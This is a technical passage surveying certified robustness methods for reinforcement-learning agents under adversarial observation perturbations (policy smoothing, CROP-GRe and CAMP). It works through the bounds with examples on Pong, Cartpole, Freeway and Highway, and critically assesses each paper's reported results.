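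With σ = 0.2, the 74% guarantee holds for B = 0.2. An attacker who spreads this budget evenly over 100 steps can use 0.02 per step, because 0.02 × √100 = 0.2. A Pong frame has 7,056 pixels, so a perturbation of length 0.02 spread evenly over the frame changes each pixel by about 0.06 of a brightness level. An attacker who used the entire budget on one frame could change each pixel by about 0.6 of a level.

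A larger σ makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the game harder to play. Suppose an agent with σ = 0.2 wins 99% of its games and one with σ = 0.4 wins 90%. At B = 0.2, the guarantees are 91% and 78%, so less noise is better. At B = 0.6, they are 25% and 41%, so more noise is better. Gaussian-augmented training affects the certificate only through p, by helping the agent win more often at the σ it will use.

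The formula also shows why the agent uses one noise draw per step. If it used M noisy copies of each observation, the attacker's perturbation would appear in every copy, so the concatenated copies would shift by √M times the perturbation's length. With 100 copies, the theorem would give the same guarantee as for a single draw with ten times the budget. Averaging can still help if it raises p enough, but an agent that averages 10,000 copies, as in CROP-LoAct, gets almost no guarantee from this theorem.

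### From wins to graded rewards

Most tasks have more than two outcomes, so Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem separately to each reward level x, where "winning" means earning at least x. The average of a nonnegative reward is the area under the curve of P(reward ≥ x) against x, so integrating the lower bounds on these probabilities gives a lower bound on the average.

Suppose an agent earns 20 in 90% of its episodes, 10 in 9% and nothing in 1%, for an average of 18.9. It earns at least 10 with probability 0.99 and at least 20 with probability 0.90. At B = σ, these probabilities can fall to 0.908 and 0.611. The average reward under attack is therefore at least 10 × 0.908 + 10 × 0.611 = 15.2. At B = 2σ, the guaranteed average is 8.6.

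The probabilities have to come from a sample of unattacked episodes played with the noise on. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives an error margin that holds for all reward levels at once. For m episodes and an error probability α, the margin is

√(ln(2/α) / 2m),

or 0.0136 for 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05. Even if the agent earned the maximum in all 10,000 episodes, the method could credit it with a probability of only 98.6%. The guarantee for the maximum reward would then fall to 50% at B = 2.2σ.

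In Cartpole, the agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, so the total reward is a sum of 200 yes-or-no outcomes that can be bounded separately. Kumar and colleagues bound each survival probability with the exact binomial method at 99.975% confidence, so that all 200 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. If the pole stays up for all 200 steps in each of 10,000 episodes, the lower bound at each step is about 99.92%, and the guarantee for a step falls to 50% only at B = 3.1σ. In the Cartpole experiments, this method gave slightly better certificates than the inequality.

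### Four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence for each certificate.

| Task | Agent | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | DQN, four measurements per frame | 1 for each step survived, up to 200 |
| one-round Pong | DQN, 84 × 84 screens | 1 for winning the first point, otherwise 0 |
| Freeway, hard mode | DQN, 84 × 84 screens | game score after 250 steps |
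| Mountain Car | DDPG, position and velocity | 1 for reaching the goal within 999 steps, otherwise 0 |

The Atari games were made random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. They are otherwise deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen. Such an agent would be perfectly robust to observation perturbations, which would make the test useless.

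On Cartpole and one-round Pong, the certified average reward of the smoothed agents was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack. No attacker within the budget could therefore have pushed the smoothed agents' average reward as low as one practical attack pushed that of the undefended agents. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this result for Freeway or Mountain Car, although their attacks harmed the undefended agents there too.

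The certificate adds no computation during play beyond drawing the noise. The rest of the computation happens beforehand, when the agent plays 10,000 episodes. This took a little over an hour for one-round Pong, at about 0.4 seconds per episode, and nearly four hours for Freeway.

### Attacks that save their budget

An attacker with a budget for the whole episode needs to decide when to spend it. The attack Kumar and colleagues designed for DQN agents proceeds as follows at each step:

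1. Compute the Q-values at the true observation and list the actions whose value is below the best one by more than a threshold.
2. For each listed action, run PGD until the agent would choose it, and stop at once to avoid wasting budget.
3. Use the perturbation that leads to the listed action with the lowest Q-value. If no listed action is within reach, leave the observation alone and keep the budget.

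A high threshold saves the budget for moments when a mistake would lose a lot of reward. They tried several thresholds and reported the most damaging one for each budget. For the Mountain Car agent, which has continuous actions, the attack minimises the Q-value of the resulting action plus a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation. The penalty discourages large perturbations that would do little harm.

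Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents by averaging the Q-values over 128 noise draws before computing each gradient. This attack did much less damage than the certificate allows. They could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak, and both are plausible. The certificate covers a worst-case game in which one coordinate of the first observation decides the outcome. The attack may change the action the agent prefers on average, but the agent acts on a single noise draw that the attacker cannot predict, and it may still choose well on that draw.

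### Why the certificate fails for full Pong

The certificate was vacuous for a complete game of Pong. Kumar and colleagues explain that the formula is based on a worst-case game in which one perturbation can affect all future rewards. In Pong, only the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum carry over from one point to the next, so a perturbation that makes the agent lose one point has little effect on later points.

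Suppose the rounds are completely separate and the agent wins 95% of them. An attacker who spends σ on a round can lower the agent's chance of winning it to 74% at worst. If the attacker does this in every round, the agent still wins the game by about 21 to 7. That is about 28 rounds, so the attacker needs a total budget of √28 · σ, or 5.3σ. But at B = 5.3σ, the full-game formula guarantees almost nothing. The lowest possible score is −21, and even if an agent had won 10,000 unattacked games 21–0, its guaranteed average score would be below −20.9 with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin. An exact binomial bound would raise it only to about −19.7.

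Adding more noise wouldn't solve this, because covering a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds would require σ to grow at the same rate, and a longer game doesn't make the agent more tolerant of noise. A better certificate for such games would have to use the near-independence of the rounds. For example, one could try to prove a minimum chance of winning a round from every possible starting position, and then combine the rounds. That is harder than sampling whole games, because an attacker might influence where the next round starts.

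The failure matters beyond Pong because many practical tasks are long series of loosely connected episodes, such as a robot picking up one object after another. Certifying each episode separately would be more informative than issuing a single certificate for a day's work, which would be nearly useless.

### CROP-GRe and the median reward

Wu and colleagues also smooth whole episodes, in a method they call CROP-GRe. Its agent draws noise once per step, like the policy-smoothing agent. The attacker, however, has a limit of ε at every step, so its budget over H steps is at most ε√H.

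CROP-GRe offers two bounds. The expectation bound relies on a limit to how fast the average reward can fall as the perturbations grow:

average under attack ≥ average without attack − (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ,

where J_min and J_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For an agent that wins 95% of its games at ε√H = σ, it guarantees only 15%, compared with 74% from the formula above. Wu and colleagues call this bound loose. It charges every agent the same amount per unit of perturbation, twice the steepest rate that is mathematically possible, and the rate is far lower still for an agent that nearly always wins.

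The percentile bound is tighter. To bound the p-th percentile of the reward under attack, CROP-GRe takes a lower percentile of the reward without an attack:

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

With σ = 0.2, ε = 0.02 and H = 100 steps, ε√H equals σ, so the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked rewards. For an episode of 400 steps, it is at least the 2.3rd percentile. The bound is always a reward the agent earned in a sampled episode, so a bound for Pong is a whole number of points. With 10,000 sampled episodes, the lowest reward can serve as a lower bound only for percentiles of about 0.03 or higher, so the median can be bounded only when ε√H is at most about 3.4σ.

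The percentile bound holds even against an attacker who reacts to noise already drawn, although its proof excludes such an attacker by treating the perturbations as one fixed vector. This follows because the policy-smoothing theorem, applied with B = ε√H to the event that the reward reaches a given level, gives the same percentile formula. The two methods therefore differ in their proofs and in how they summarise the reward.

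The agents Wu and colleagues compared ranked in much the same order by reward bound as by single-action certificate. RADIAL did best on Freeway, and the two versions of SA-DQN did best on Pong. A larger σ again barely helped GaussAug on Freeway. Some agents earned the same reward under PGD but had very different certificates, so testing with PGD alone would not have revealed the difference.

### CAMP: training for a larger certified budget

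Policy smoothing does not specify how best to train the agent. *CAMP in the Odyssey* argues that Gaussian-augmented training is a poor choice because its loss only trains the network to predict rewards from noisy observations and has no term that favors a larger certified radius. The radius is the largest budget B at which the guaranteed average reward stays above a chosen target ξ. It is computed by a numerical search, which has no gradient, so training cannot increase it directly.

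CAMP, short for Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy, therefore uses a substitute. Let q be the average unattacked reward, rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1, and let x be the target ξ on the same scale. The average stays above the target for every budget up to

σ · [Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(x)].

This bound uses only the average reward, which makes the guarantee weaker. For the agent that averages 18.9 out of 20, it guarantees 14.5 at B = σ instead of 15.2. The radius grows with the average reward, which drops when noise or an attack causes a wrong action, so CAMP next considers single decisions. For these it uses the radius from CROP-LoAct, which grows with the gap between the two highest Q-values. The training loss is designed to widen this gap.

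This reasoning is partly heuristic. A wider gap at each step doesn't necessarily produce a better guarantee for the episode, especially if the network favours the wrong action. But the final certificate doesn't depend on this reasoning, because CAMP computes it after training by policy smoothing, which is valid no matter how the agent learned.

### The loss and the reference network

For each noisy observation, the added loss is

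λ · max(0, g − gap),

where gap is the lead of the best action over the runner-up. The desired gap g is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current batch. If the two leading actions have values of 5.0 and 4.6, the batch ranges over 3 and λ = 1, the loss is 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Few observations can have a gap as large as the whole range, so the loss keeps pushing almost everywhere.

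Adding this term directly to the DQN loss led to overestimated Q-values. This is unsurprising, because one way to widen the gap is to raise the best action's value.

CAMP avoids the problem with two networks, an arrangement called policy imitation:

- The reference network learns by ordinary Gaussian-augmented DQN training. It supplies realistic Q-values and never sees the gap loss.
- The primary network, which becomes the final agent, does not learn from rewards directly. Its imitation loss compares its softmax probabilities with those of the reference network. The gap loss applies to it as well, but only where the reference network agrees about which of the two actions is better.

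In the example, the reference network's softmax gives the two actions probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. As the primary network's gap widens, the imitation loss rises with a slope of at most 0.40, while the gap loss falls with slope λ. *CAMP in the Odyssey* tests values of λ from 0.5 to 16, so with two actions the gap loss would outweigh the imitation loss at every tested value. The imitation loss then mainly determines which action ranks first, not how large the gap is. This fits the finding that λ usually made little difference to the certified reward, except when a small λ was combined with strong noise or a large λ with weak noise.

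In Cartpole and Highway, the two networks learn at the same time, taking turns to act and storing their experience in separate memories. In the Atari games, the reference network first trains for 10 million steps. The primary network then starts as a copy of it and trains for another million steps while the reference network stays fixed.

### Results by task and noise level

The comparison in *CAMP in the Odyssey* used DQN agents, the same noise for training and certification, and 10,000 episodes per certificate. For Atari games, budgets and noise are given for pixel values between 0 and 1.

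| Task | σ tested | Certified reward of CAMP against the baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole, one frame | 0.2 to 1.0 | higher at every σ; NoisyNet got no useful certificate at σ = 0.2 |
| Cartpole, five frames | 0.2 to 1.0 | higher at every σ; double at σ = 0.4 for budgets from 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | clearly higher at every σ |
| one-round Pong | 0.05 and 0.1 | slightly higher, mostly for budgets from 0.04 to 0.25 |
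| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | slightly higher, mostly for budgets from 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | slightly higher, mostly for budgets up to 0.3 |

NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights, did worse than Gaussian-augmented training on Cartpole. It had also done worse in earlier trials, so the Atari comparison includes only CAMP and Gaussian-augmented training.

The headline claim is that CAMP achieves up to twice the certified reward of the baselines. The text identifies only one setting with a doubling, Cartpole with five frames at σ = 0.4. The paper plots certified rewards as curves without a table of values, so readers can't calculate exact ratios for the other settings. "Up to twice" accurately describes the best case but not the typical gain, which was small on screen-based games.

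For a fixed σ, the policy-smoothing certificate depends only on how well the agent plays under noise without an attacker, so if CAMP has a higher certified reward, its agent must have played better under noise. At σ = 0.4, a budget of B = 1.0 is 2.5σ, and a modest improvement can double the guarantee, as the step from 95% to 99% showed. At B = 0.2, or σ/2, the agents must have differed much more for the guarantee to double. If the baseline survived to a given step half the time without an attack, the CAMP agent would have needed to do so 79% of the time.

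CAMP may learn much better from noisy observations. During training at higher noise, it did reach higher rewards earlier than the Gaussian baseline. The baseline agent at σ = 0.4 may instead have come from an unlucky training run, since CAMP's advantage is largest at this one noise level. According to the artifact appendix of *CAMP in the Odyssey*, published with the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, DQN training can be highly unstable and results may vary between graphics cards. The scripts in the appendix reproduce the Cartpole result with one frame at σ = 0.2, not the doubling, though anyone can change the settings and run the other cases. Training several agents per method at σ = 0.4 would show which explanation is right, and each run takes about an hour or less.

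The Gaussian baseline in *CAMP in the Odyssey* didn't match the results of Kumar and colleagues, possibly because its implementation used a different software library and rescaled pixel values to between 0 and 1.

The paper also gives as evidence the smallest gap between the two best Q-values over 10,000 episodes, which was 0 for Gaussian-augmented training and NoisyNet and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. This difference is too small to matter. A continuous Q-function that prefers different actions in different parts of the observation space must have ties somewhere, and some of the hundreds of thousands of observations will be close to a tie. The average gap, or the gap when a mistake would greatly reduce the reward, would better measure the effect of the loss.

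### CAMP under attack, and what it costs

*CAMP in the Odyssey* also attacks the trained agents with PGD and with APGD, a version that gradually reduces its step size. The published attack procedure adds no noise when the agent acts, so these tests measure the effect of noise training alone. In Atari games, agents trained with noise withstood the attacks better than agents trained without it, both with CAMP and with plain Gaussian augmentation. But on Bank Heist, the Gaussian agents' reward fell quickly as the attack budget grew, while CAMP agents kept more of theirs. On Highway, all the Gaussian agents lost a lot of reward at budgets of 0.4 or more, while CAMP agents trained with noise were unaffected.

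These results support noise training more directly than Kos and Song's FGSM tests did. However, the attacks start using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the most damaging moments, so an attacker that learned when to use it could do more harm.

CAMP roughly doubles the training time on most tasks. On an Nvidia H100 graphics card, one-round Pong took 27.9 hours with CAMP and 12.7 with Gaussian-augmented training, while Highway took 13.8 and 7.0 hours. On Atari, CAMP got an extra million steps of training that the baseline didn't, so some of its small advantage there might come from training longer.

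### Continuous actions and bad episodes

CAMP works only with a finite set of actions, because its loss compares the two best ones. Policy smoothing has no such restriction, because its proof doesn't depend on the form of the action. The same formula certifies the Pong agent and the Mountain Car agent, which chooses how hard to accelerate. The guarantee for S-PPO limits how far an attack can shift a single action but does not bound the resulting reward. One could also certify the total reward of an S-PPO agent by playing many episodes. But S-PPO takes the median over several noisy copies of each observation, and with five copies the guarantee at budget B would be only as strong as the single-draw guarantee at 2.2B.

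*CAMP in the Odyssey* lists training continuous-control agents for a better reward certificate as future work. The loss would need a replacement for the gap between Q-values, perhaps a penalty on how much the action varies between noisy copies of the same observation.

Li, Panda and Xiang's 2026 paper concerns lower bounds for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where an agent's worst episodes matter more than its typical ones. Policy smoothing bounds the whole distribution of rewards, so it can also guarantee an average reward for the worst episodes, but this guarantee shrinks quickly as the attack budget grows. The agent that averages 18.9 out of 20 averages 9 in the worst tenth of its unattacked episodes. At B = σ, smoothing guarantees an overall average above 15, but only 0.8 for the worst tenth. An attack within that budget could raise the share of episodes in which the agent earns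 nothing from 1% to 9%, and these would make up nearly all of the worst tenth.
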